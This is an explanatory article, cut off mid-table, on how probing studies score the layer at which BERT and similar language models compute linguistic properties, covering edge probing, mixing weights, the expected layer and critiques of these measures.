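# How probing studies score the layer at which a language model computes a linguistic property

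## What a layer is and what a probe measures

The language models that probing studies examine turn each piece of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and then revise that vector in a series of steps, called layers. A probing study trains a small classifier, the probe, on these vectors to test whether it can predict a linguistic property from them, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers probe every layer and compare the scores to try to find the layer at which the model computes the property. Much of this work dates from 2018 to 2022 and concerns BERT, a model from Google. A 2019 study reported that BERT handles linguistic properties in the same order as older language software, which tagged words first and resolved pronouns last. Models have changed a great deal since then, but researchers still use the method. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised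 models learning from speech* (2026) follows nine levels of linguistic structure through the layers of speech models.

### The layers of an encoder

BERT is an encoder, a model that takes in a whole text and returns one vector for each token. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two sizes in *BERT*: BERT-base, with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large, with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. For training, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of these, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another. Neither task uses grammatical labels, so any grammar that a probe finds in the vectors is a by-product of the training.

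A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model looks up a vector for each token (its embedding), then adds a vector for the token's position and another for the text segment it belongs to. The result is layer 0. The token embedding of "brand" is the same in "a global brand" and "they brand the cattle", and layer 0 contains no information about the neighbouring words that would distinguish the noun from the verb.

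Every layer above that has the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced under the name Transformer. It has two parts. Self-attention computes a weighted sum over all the tokens of the text for each token, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, so self-attention is the only place where information passes from one token to another. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $H^{(\ell-1)}$ stands for all the vectors of the layer below, the computation is

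$$a_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}(h_i^{(\ell-1)}, H^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(a_i + \mathrm{FeedForward}(a_i)\big)$$

LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. The plus sign matters for probing because each part adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. This addition is called a residual connection, and the path that runs upward through all the additions is the residual stream.

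In BERT-base, a token's vector after an attention step comes, on average, mostly from the token itself. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of each attention step exactly into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself, and compared the lengths of the two vectors. The other tokens accounted for 18.8% on average, with a range from 1.3% to 61.3%. Using the attention weights alone, as many earlier studies had, would have given 97.1%. The measurement leaves out the feed-forward networks, and it compares the size of the vectors rather than the information in them. A small addition can be enough to show whether "brand" is a noun. Small additions also accumulate across layers. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found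 that the vectors of one word in different sentences are much less alike in the upper layers of BERT and two other models than in the lower ones.

A vector high up in the model still belongs, roughly, to the token at the bottom of its column. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) cites the residual connections as the reason researchers can treat it that way. The residual stream also carries a property forward until some layer overwrites it, so a property that becomes available at layer 3 will often still be available at layer 10. A good probe score at layer 10 is therefore weak evidence that layer 10 computed the property.

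### The probe

Belinkov (2021) describes the general procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. A model $f$ represents a text $x$ at layer $\ell$ as a vector $f_\ell(x)$. The researcher runs a corpus with linguistic labels $z$ through the model, stores the vectors, trains a classifier $g: f_\ell(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$ on one portion of the data, and scores it on another.

The language model's weights stay frozen throughout probing. Engineers ordinarily fine-tune BERT, meaning they continue training all of its weights on the new task. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that a probing study cannot do this because the encoder could rearrange its internal vectors to suit the probing task. The result would then no longer describe the model as its original training left it.

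The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. It misleads where most correct answers are "no", since a probe that always answers "no" then scores well. Many studies use F1 instead, which ignores correct rejections:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of labels the probe assigned correctly, $FP$ the number it assigned wrongly, and $FN$ the number it missed. With 90 correct, 20 wrong and 10 missed labels, F1 is 180/210, or about 86%. Micro-averaged F1, the usual variant in this literature, adds up the counts for all label types before dividing.

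A score of 86% means little without a baseline. Belinkov lists the baselines that researchers have used, including always guessing the most frequent label, probing simple word vectors, and probing a copy of the model with random weights. Part of any score may also come from what the probe itself learned from its training labels, and researchers disagree about how much this distorts comparisons between layers.

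### Edge probing

To compare parts of speech with coreference, a study needs one format for different tasks. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a format, called edge probing. Every example consists of one or two marked spans of a sentence and a label. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. It pools each span into one vector, joins the two vectors if there are two spans, and passes the result through a small two-layer neural network, which gives a yes-or-no decision for every possible label. The probe can therefore use information about the rest of the sentence only if the encoder has mixed it into those vectors.

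The table takes one sentence from their paper, "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand." The last two columns give F1 for BERT-base over the whole test set of each task, first with layer 0 alone and then with a learned weighted average of all layers.

| Task | Marked span or spans | Label | Layer 0 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" | noun | 88.4 | 96.7 |
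| Constituent | "is a global brand" | verb phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| Dependency | "global", "brand" | adjectival modifier | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| Entity | "Disney" | organization | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| Semantic role | "is", "The important thing about Disney" | ARG1 | 75.4 | 91.3 |
| Coreference | "Disney", "it" | true | 74.9 | 90.2 |

Tenney and colleagues illustrate dependencies with a different sentence. The dependency label here follows Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme of their dependency data. A constituent is a phrase in the sentence's grammatical structure. A dependency links a word to its head, the word it depends on. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary has the role ARG0 (the pusher) and John has the role ARG1 (the one pushed). Two expressions are coreferent if they refer to the same thing.

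In every task, the probe receives the correct spans. A parser has to find phrases before it can label them, so these figures are not comparable with parser scores.

The layer-0 column shows how much of each task needs no context. Most words have one usual part of speech, and a phrase that begins with "is" is probably a verb phrase. The difference between the columns is what the encoder's layers can add, and it runs from 5.3 points for entities to 18.3 for constituents. Some of this difference is easy to obtain. In the same study, Tenney and colleagues worked with ELMo, a predecessor of BERT made of recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. Giving the layer-0 probe one neighbouring token on each side closed 72% of the average gap to the full model. When they replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, the scores still beat layer 0, and the learned weights accounted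 for somewhat over 70% of the full model's gain.

### Findings from before BERT

The idea that lower layers hold simpler structure is older than BERT. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) examined recurrent, Transformer and convolutional language models (a convolutional network combines neighbouring words through a sliding window). A linear probe predicted part of speech best from the first layer of the four-layer recurrent model, the second of six in the Transformer and the third of sixteen in the convolutional model. In all three, constituents were predicted best at the same layer as part of speech or a higher one, and pronoun coreference did best near the top. For coreference, however, they trained no probe, and instead picked the preceding noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's, after an adjustment for local syntax. The pattern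 is suggestive, but part of the distance between syntax and coreference may come from the change of method.

In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) trained recurrent networks on four tasks and used the same method to probe every layer. They probed for a word's part of speech, the label of the phrase directly above the word in the syntax tree (its parent), and the next two labels up. In the network trained to label semantic roles, probe accuracy peaked at layer 1 for part of speech, layer 2 for the parent label, and layer 3 for the two higher labels. They concluded that deeper layers correspond to higher levels of the tree.

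Their language model, the network whose training most resembles BERT's, fits this less well. The table shows its accuracy in per cent at each layer. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the improvement from layer 0 to layer 2 that occurs by layer 1.

| Label to predict | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Share at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
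| Part of speech | 86.1 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 65% |
| Parent | 81.3 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 54% |
| Grandparent | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 | 39% |
| Great-grandparent | 42.5 | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 | 21% |

All four labels peak at layer 2, so comparing their best layers gives no order. Comparing gains, using the same twenty numbers, orders the labels exactly by their height in the tree, because higher labels get more of their improvement at layer 2.

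### Three meanings of "computed at a layer"

The disagreement arises because "the model computes this property at layer $k$" can mean at least three things.

Saying that a model computes a property at layer $k$ can mean that the property is most readable there, so a probe on that layer scores higher than a probe on any other. It can also mean that the property is first gained there, so a probe with access to layer $k$ does better than one that has only the layers below. These can be different layers because the residual stream carries information forward from earlier layers. For example, if a middle layer of BERT were the first to encode that "it" refers to Disney, and later layers kept that information but removed other information around it, coreference would be gained in the middle layer and most readable in a later one.

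The remaining meaning is that the model uses the property at layer $k$, so removing the information there would change the model's predictions. A probe score alone does not show this. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing, because the probe and the model are trained separately, and nothing guarantees that the model uses the information the probe finds. He cites experiments he ran with Ravichander and Hovy in which a property had the same value in every one of the model's training examples, so it was useless for the model's task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's vectors. In reporting their BERT results, Tenney, Das and Pavlick also caution that observing a pattern in the vectors does not show how the model uses it.

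Researchers who accept that caution still disagree about what the order of the layers means. Tenney, Das and Pavlick hold that the order is real, and that BERT represents simple syntax in its lower layers and more complex meaning higher up. Others hold that the order comes from the scores, so summarising the same layers differently or choosing different examples can shift it or make it vanish. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue that the question has no definite answer until one specifies which information counts as usable, by what kind of probe, and beyond what baseline.

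## The case for a processing order: mixing weights and expected layer

The claim that BERT handles language in steps rests mainly on *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT learns linguistic abstractions or is just very good at summarising which words occur together. They compared its layers with the pipelines that engineers used to build, in which one program tags each word with a part of speech, a parser uses the tags to work out the grammatical structure, and further programs use that structure to find semantic roles and coreference. Engineers chose the order of these steps, but nobody chose one for BERT, so finding the same order in its layers would suggest that training had produced a similar division of work.

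The study used eight edge-probing tasks, six of which were illustrated earlier with the sentence about Disney. The seventh, semantic proto-roles, replaces a single role such as ARG0 with a set of properties, such as whether the participant acted on purpose or changed state. In the eighth, relation classification, the probe predicts how two nouns in a sentence are related, for example whether one names the cause of the other. Tenney and colleagues trained the same kind of probe for every task on frozen BERT-base and BERT-large, scored the probes with micro-averaged F1, and summarised the layers in two ways.

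### Mixing weights and the centre of gravity

One way is to give the probe all the layers at once and see which ones it relies on. For each token, the probe receives a weighted average of that token's vectors from every layer, and it learns the weights during training. This technique, scalar mixing, comes from the ELMo model. For token $i$ and task $\tau$, the average is

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

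where $L$ is the number of the top layer, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Training sets one number $a_\tau^{(\ell)}$ for each layer, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The factor $\gamma_\tau$ scales the whole average up or down. In BERT-large, this adds only 26 numbers to the probe. The weights are the same for every token and every example of a task, so the probe cannot use layer 4 for easy words and layer 15 for hard ones. It has to settle on one mixture for all of them.

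Tenney and colleagues read a high weight as evidence that a layer contains more information relevant to the task. To get one figure per task, they calculated the centre of gravity, which is the average layer number weighted by the mixing weights:

$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

Suppose a model has layers 0 to 4 and a probe learns the weights 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30. The centre of gravity is then 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.05 + 1.20 = 2.75.

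The figure is hard to interpret when the weights are nearly equal. Equal weights give a centre of gravity of $L/2$, or 12 in BERT-large, and a probe that relies only on layers 11 to 13 can give the same result. To tell such cases apart, Tenney and colleagues also reported how far the weights depart from a uniform distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} \log\big((L+1)\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}\big)$$

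This is zero when all the layers have equal weights, and it grows as the weight gathers on fewer layers.

Some evidence suggests that the weights are not just accidents of training. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied scalar mixing to a Dutch version of BERT and to a multilingual one. The probe had no information about the order of the layers, so it could have given neighbouring layers quite different weights, but the weights mostly changed smoothly from one layer to the next. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models add and remove useful information gradually. However, the weights also depend on the length of each layer's vectors, because a layer with vectors twice as long needs only half the weight to make the same contribution.

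### Cumulative scores and the expected layer

Mixing weights are parameters of the probe and do not measure how many examples it labels correctly, so they do not show the first layer at which a probe can label an example correctly. Probing each layer separately does not show this well either, because information about a span may be spread over several layers, and a higher layer may lose information that a lower one had.

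Tenney and colleagues therefore trained a series of probes for each task. The probe $P^{(0)}$ receives only layer 0, $P^{(1)}$ receives a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to $P^{(L)}$, which receives a mix of all layers. For eight tasks on BERT-large, this makes 200 probes, each with its own mixing weights. Every probe has access to everything the previous one had, plus one more layer. The differential score is the change in F1 that comes with that layer:

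$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these changes:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{1\,\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + 2\,\Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + L\,\Delta_\tau^{(L)}}{\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}$$

The following invented scores show the calculation.

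| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative score | 80 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 94 |
| Differential score | | 10 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Layer number × differential score | | 10 | 6 | 6 | −4 |

The differential scores add up to 14, which is the last score minus the first, and the bottom row adds up to 18. The expected layer is 18/14, or about 1.3. This is lower than layer 3, where the score is best, because most of the improvement comes at layer 1.

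Both sums start at layer 1 because Tenney and colleagues wanted to describe the layers that process context, and they treated examples that the probe can label from the word embeddings alone as trivial. If the formula counted the first 80 points as a gain at layer 0, the expected layer in the example would fall to 18/94, or about 0.2. A second task with scores of 40, 50, 53, 55 and 54 has the same gains from context, but its expected layer would be 18/54, or about 0.3. The two tasks would seem to differ in depth only because one is easier to label without context. Leaving out layer 0 gives 1.3 for both. The formula also leaves out examples that the probe still gets wrong with all layers available.

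Tenney and colleagues call the result a "pseudo" expectation. If the score were accuracy, and every example stayed correct once a probe got it right, each differential score would be the share of examples that first became correct at that layer. The expected layer would then be the average layer at which examples first became correct. F1 is not an average over examples, so the formula only approximates that value.

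Differential scores can also be negative, unlike probabilities. In the invented example, the drop at layer 4 subtracts 4 from the numerator and 1 from the denominator. This lowers the expected layer to 18/14, or about 1.3, from the 22/15, or about 1.5, it would have been if the score had stayed at 95. A loss near the top of the model can therefore make a task appear to be handled in lower layers. Tenney and colleagues saw such losses in the last one or two layers and attributed them to overfitting, because the added layer can give the probe distracting features.

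An expected layer is also an average, so the task may not improve at or near that layer. If a task in BERT-large gets 90% of its improvement at layer 1 and the other 10% at layer 24, its expected layer is 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.3, even though layers 2 to 23 contribute nothing. Readers need the differential scores for each layer to rule out a case like this.

The expected layer measures where a property is gained, which is one possible meaning of "computed at a layer". The centre of gravity is closer to another meaning, where the property is most readable, although the probe reads a mixture of layers rather than a single one.

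### The order in BERT-large and BERT-base

Tenney and colleagues found the same general trend in BERT-large with both scores. Parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The expected layer rose from about 3.4 for parts of speech to about 9.5 for coreference, and the centre of gravity rose from about 11.7 to about 15.8. The tasks in between have similar centres of gravity, and critics have since re-analysed the results to test whether such differences are statistically reliable.

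The other three tasks fit the order less well. In their summary, Tenney and colleagues place entity labels between parsing and semantic roles. But many entity examples became correct at layer 1, the rest followed slowly over the higher layers, and the mixing weights showed only a weak preference for any part of the model. For semantic relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to uniform and the score improved gradually across nearly all layers. Near-uniform weights put the centre of gravity close to 12 for any task, by the arithmetic above, so the centre of gravity does not identify a location for these two tasks.

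Tenney and colleagues concluded that syntactic information is easier to localise than semantic information. They left open whether this is because BERT has trouble representing the right abstractions for the semantic tasks or because semantic information is harder to localise in any model. Coreference was resolved in the later layers, but scores for relations and proto-roles improved across almost all layers, so the results do not show that meaning as a whole belongs to the upper layers.

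BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Tenney and colleagues describe this as stretching, meaning that a task centred a third of the way up the 12-layer model would also be centred about a third of the way up the 24-layer one. This is evidence against the idea that each step takes a fixed number of layers, and layer numbers from the two models are comparable only after dividing by the number of layers in each. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, later calculated expected layers in BERT-base for seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. They reaffirmed the experimental findings but disputed the interpretation, because the tasks differ in how much text their examples span.

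### Why the two scores give different depths

The two scores give the same general order but put the same tasks at very different depths. In BERT-large, the differential scores for many tasks were highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Coreference, the last task in the order, has an expected layer of about 9.5, which is lower than the mixing weights' centre of gravity for parts of speech, the first task. A claim that a task is at layer 10 of BERT is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the score used.

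Tenney and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts. A probe can guess the labels of many examples from shallow statistics with little context, and only the harder examples need the later layers. For instance, two mentions of "Disney" in one sentence very probably refer to the same company, but linking "it" to "Disney" is harder. Since most examples are easy, they lower the expected layer.

The mixing weights come from a single probe that must handle both easy and hard examples. Tenney and colleagues found the highest weights on or just after the last layers that still improved the score, most clearly in tasks whose weights were concentrated on a few layers. A probe that relies on an upper layer can still handle the easy examples, because the residual stream can carry information forward from lower layers.

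If this explanation is right, the expected layer describes a typical example that needs context, and the centre of gravity lies closer to the layer that adds the last useful information. The explanation fits the data, but testing it directly would require scoring easy and hard examples separately.

The shortcuts also limit which words affect an expected layer. In the development data, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, so the expected layer for parts of speech depends on a small minority of words. An ambiguous word like "brand" may influence it, while a word like "the" has almost no effect. The claim that part of speech comes first therefore applies to ambiguous words, not to most words in a text.

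### Individual sentences out of order

The order holds on average, but single sentences can depart from it. Some sentences in OntoNotes, a corpus with several kinds of linguistic labels, are annotated for five of the tasks. Tenney and colleagues collected the cumulative probes' predictions for these sentences and used a rule of thumb to pick out ambiguous ones. They show how the predicted labels for two of these ambiguous sentences changed across the layers of BERT-base.

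| Text | Task | Change in the predicted label | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" | Semantic role | settles on ARG1, the one being "smoked" | 2–3 |
| "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" | Entity | from a place to an organisation | 3–7 |
| "china today blacked out a cnn interview" | Part of speech | from common noun to proper noun | 3–5 |
| "china today blacked out a cnn interview" | Entity | from a date to an organisation | 4–5 |
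| "china today blacked out a cnn interview" | Semantic role | begins to favour ARG0, the one acting | 6–9 |

In the first sentence, "toronto" is a sports team, and "smoked" means "beat badly". The probes' predictions stabilized for the semantic role before the entity type, the reverse of the usual order. Tenney and colleagues suggest that BERT used the role to correct the entity type, because a team is more likely than a city to be what someone "smoked". Older pipelines generally could not do this, because each program passed its decision on and could not revise it later.

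The sequence is consistent with that account but does not establish it. The word "playoffs", and "hits" later in the sentence, also suggest a team, and BERT could use those words without working out who did what to whom. Testing the account would require removing the role information and checking whether the entity type still changed. The labels at different layers also come from separately trained probes, so a change of label may partly reflect a difference between two probes.

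The second sentence shows that an early label can be provisional. "China Today" is the name of a television network here, but the probes at first labeled "today" as an ordinary date. The part of speech then changed first, the entity type next and the semantic role last, so the sentence is less of an exception to the usual order than the initial error suggests.

Tenney and colleagues described their work as exploratory and limited to one encoder, and said that further work was needed to show how general the trends are. They also warned that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not prove that the pattern is absent. If one probe does not find a property in the lower layers, a different probe still might.

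### Small syntactic units before larger ones

One problem with the 2019 result is that it compares unlike tasks. Phrase labelling and pronoun linking differ in their label sets, examples and error rates at layer 0. *Derivational Probing* (2025) avoids this by comparing parts of the same syntax tree, using one kind of probe and one set of sentences. Of the later studies that use the expected layer, it gives the most direct support for a processing order.

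The study examines the order in which BERT links the words of a sentence. BERT might first link the words inside each phrase and then attach the phrases to the main verb (bottom-up). It might instead start with the main verb and fill in the phrases afterwards (top-down), or do both at about the same pace (parallel). The links between the main verb and its direct dependents make up the macro-syntactic structure, and the links inside a phrase make up a micro-syntactic structure. In "The concert caused a major stir", the macro-syntactic structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir". One micro-syntactic structure links "The" to "concert", and another links "a" and "major" to "stir".

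The study finds these links with a structural probe, a method that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps each vector into a new space, where the distance between two words should match the number of links between them in the dependency tree:

$$d(i,j) = \big\| B_\ell\, m_i^{\ell} - B_\ell\, m_j^{\ell} \big\|$$

Here $m_i^{\ell}$ is the scalar mix of layers 0 to $\ell$ for word $i$, as in cumulative scoring. In the example, "The" is one link away from "concert" and two links away from "caused". An algorithm then joins all the words into a tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the unlabelled undirected attachment score (UUAS), the share of the correct links that appear in this tree, ignoring their labels and direction. A tree with four of the five correct links in the example scores 80%.

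*Derivational Probing* uses UUAS instead of F1 in the expected-layer formula, and applies the formula separately to the macro-syntactic structure and to each phrase. Unlike F1, UUAS is a simple proportion, which removes one reason for calling the expectation "pseudo", though its gains can still be negative. In earlier work that probed single layers, UUAS peaked in the middle of the model and then fell. In *Derivational Probing*, it levelled off around the middle layers without falling. The paper attributes this to the mix, which gives the probe continued access to the lower layers.

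The study took single-clause sentences from Wikipedia that followed one of four common patterns, and sampled 40,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The reference trees came from spaCy, an automatic parser, so the probe learned to match the parser's analysis, including any mistakes. The study trained every probe with five random seeds.

| Model | Expected layer of phrases compared with the macro-syntactic structure | Interpretation in the study |
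|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | lower in all four sentence patterns | bottom-up |
| BERT-large | lower in all four sentence patterns | bottom-up |
| GPT-2 small | close together | parallel |
| GPT-2 medium | close together | parallel |

For BERT, this is good evidence that the order is not just a side effect of comparing different tasks. However, it covers less than the 2019 claim because it concerns only the order within syntax. It does not show whether semantic roles come after syntax, or coreference after semantic roles. The study also acknowledges that meaning may help the probe, since it did not separate syntactic from semantic cues.

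The distance between linked words might also explain the bottom-up order. Links inside a phrase usually join nearby words, while links to the main verb often join words farther apart. BERT may process short links before long ones, whatever the grammatical size of the unit. Slobodkin and colleagues raise a similar objection to the 2019 study.

The GPT-2 results show that not every Transformer language model has this order. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at every layer its vector for "concert" contains no information about the later word "caused". *Derivational Probing* reports its GPT-2 results only in an appendix, because the method tracks how a structure develops across layers and cannot track how GPT-2 builds it word by word.

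The study then tested whether the timing matters for BERT's behaviour. It used sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the verb must agree with "senators", not the nearer noun "architect". For each sentence, the researchers masked one token at a time, recorded the probability BERT assigned to it, and combined these probabilities into a sentence score. BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983.

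In BERT-base, the expected layer of the macro-syntactic structure tended to be lower in failed cases than in successful ones. In one failure, the subject "consultants" came close to its verb before the links inside the subject phrase had formed. BERT-large showed the opposite pattern. In a successful example, the subject and verb came together around layer 5, and in a failed one only around layer 12. *Derivational Probing* suggests that combining phrases into a clause works best within a certain range of layers, and that doing it too early or too late leads to errors.

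That suggestion is based on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models show opposite patterns. The comparison is also only a correlation, because an unusual sentence could disturb both the timing and the agreement. The bottom-up order has much firmer support, since it comes from the 5,000 test sentences and appears in both sizes of BERT.

### Early syntax and late semantics without a probe

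One objection to all these results is that the probe may have learned the property itself. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, looked for an order in BERT without training any probe. They found support for one, although Penn had co-written a 2022 critique of the pipeline claim.

For each token in a text, they measured how similar in direction its vector is to every other token's vector, then tested whether this similarity predicts the other vectors' lengths. If it does, they call the token a magnet. A magnet is repelling if the vectors that point the same way are shorter, and attracting if they are longer. Its strength is $R^2$, the share of the variation in length that a straight-line fit accounts for.

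They applied this to 100 paragraphs and five models: BERT, GPT-2 and versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with one to three billion parameters. In the early layers, the repelling magnets were overwhelmingly function words such as "the" and "and". The correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a function word or a content word reached 0.8 and declined in higher layers.

Liu and colleagues then tested how the magnets affect BERT's performance. They fine-tuned separate copies of BERT for part-of-speech tagging and for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros. For comparison, they also removed equal numbers of random tokens. Removing the repelling magnets in the early layers cut tagging accuracy from 91% to below 10% but had little effect on sentiment judgements. Removing the attracting magnets in the late layers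 had the reverse effect.

Because this experiment changes the model's vectors and observes the result, it comes closer than a probe score to showing what BERT uses. But it used fine-tuned copies of BERT, not the frozen model. The two tasks also differ in more than syntax and semantics. Tagging needs an answer for every token, including those whose vectors the researchers erased, while sentiment needs only one answer for the whole text. The random removals help control for this, although function words may be harder to do without than random tokens for other reasons. The experiment also compares only early with late layers, so it cannot show whether constituents come before dependencies, or semantic roles before coreference.

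## The case that the scores create the order

Critics of the pipeline claim argue that part of the order may come from how the scores are calculated. Mixing weights depend on the length of a layer's vectors as well as the information in them. The expected layer can take impossible values when adding a layer lowers a probe's score. It can also be high for a task on which the probe improves a little at every layer, even if no particular step happens high up in the model.

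### Mixing weights and vector length

A layer's contribution to a scalar mix depends on its weight times the length of its vectors. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues argue in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) that this makes the weights unreliable for comparing layers.

Suppose a model has only layers 0 and 1. Both carry the same signal, with the same amount of noise relative to their length, so the probe does best when they contribute equally. If the vectors have length 1 at layer 0 and length 10 at layer 1, equal contributions require

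$$s^{(0)} \cdot 1 = s^{(1)} \cdot 10, \qquad s^{(0)} + s^{(1)} = 1$$

The weights are then 10/11 (about 0.91) for layer 0 and 1/11 (about 0.09) for layer 1. The centre of gravity is 0.09, which suggests that almost all the information is at layer 0. If the vectors had equal length, the centre of gravity would be 0.5.

Something like this may have happened with XLNet, a Transformer that learns by predicting the tokens of a text in shuffled orders. In *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) used edge probing on eight pretrained models to compare six ways of pooling a span into one vector. The mixing weights generally followed the familiar trend, with constituents lowest, then semantic roles, then coreference. But with the two pooling methods that worked best for XLNet-large, its coreference probe put the most weight on layer 0, which contains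 no context. Toshniwal and colleagues reported this as an oddity.

Fayyaz and colleagues measured the lengths of the vectors of 500 tokens in the base sizes of XLNet and BERT, averaging over three runs. XLNet's vectors were far shorter at layer 0 than at its other layers. The researchers concluded that layer 0's large weight compensated for these short vectors and did not show how much information the layer contained. The odd result came from XLNet-large, so this explanation assumes that the large model's vectors are similarly short at layer 0.

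An appendix experiment by Toshniwal and colleagues also suggests that the weight on layer 0 overstated its importance. They replaced the learned weights with a plain average of all layers, which greatly reduced layer 0's share. XLNet-large's coreference score fell from 90.9 to 90.7 with one of the same two pooling methods and stayed at 90.8 with the other.

In BERT-large, the plain average did almost as well as the learned weights. On coreference, it scored an average of 0.3 points lower over the six pooling methods, calculated from Toshniwal and colleagues' scores. If such different mixtures score nearly the same, the probing data determine the weights only loosely. The weights are not arbitrary, though, because Toshniwal and colleagues found them fairly consistent across pooling methods for the same model and task.

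### How much vector length matters for BERT

BERT, the model in the original claim, has vectors of about the same length at every layer, so the objection is weaker for it. Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even BERT's small differences in length might affect the conclusions. However, a layer's vectors have roughly the same length whatever the task. If two tasks use the layers in the same proportions, vector length shifts both centres of gravity by the same amount, so it cannot make one task come before the other.

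Vector length can change the order of tasks that draw on different layers. Suppose one task draws equally on layers 1 and 4, and another only on layer 2. If vectors at every layer are equally long, the tasks' centres of gravity are 2.5 and 2. If the vectors at layer 1 were a third as long as the others, the first task would need weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to still draw equally on both layers. Its centre of gravity would fall to 1.75, below the other task's.

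A reversal like this requires either a large difference in vector length or two tasks with similar centres of gravity. In BERT-large, the centres of gravity for parts of speech and coreference are about four layers apart, at 11.7 and 15.8. Vector length is unlikely to explain that gap if BERT-large's vectors are as similar in length as BERT-base's. Length could still affect the order of the tasks in between, which have similar centres of gravity.

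Vector lengths are more likely to distort comparisons between models, because each model has its own pattern of lengths. For example, *What's so special about BERT's layers?* reports that the Dutch BERT makes more use of its word embeddings than the multilingual one. But a larger weight on layer 0 could also result from the Dutch model having shorter vectors at that layer.

As a remedy, Fayyaz and colleagues propose normalising the vectors just before mixing them, so that every layer enters the sum at the same scale. In their appendix, they repeat the mixing-weight analysis with this normalisation for BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that learns to detect replaced tokens. Researchers who have already trained a probe can make a rougher correction by multiplying each weight by the average length of that layer's vectors.

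Normalising equalises the lengths of whole vectors, but a probe may need only a small part of each one. If most of a vector's length comes from a component that is the same for every token, the useful part stays short after normalising, and the probe still needs a larger weight to compensate. For their main results, Fayyaz and colleagues stopped using mixing weights and scored each layer separately by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors.

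### Falling scores and the expected layer

The expected layer largely avoids the problem of vector length, because it depends on how well the probes label examples and not on the size of their weights. However, negative gains can lower the expected layer and even push it outside the range of possible values, as the following invented scores for a four-layer model show.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
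|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative score | 90 | 91 | 91 | 91.5 | 91 |
| Gain | | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer number × gain | | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −2 |

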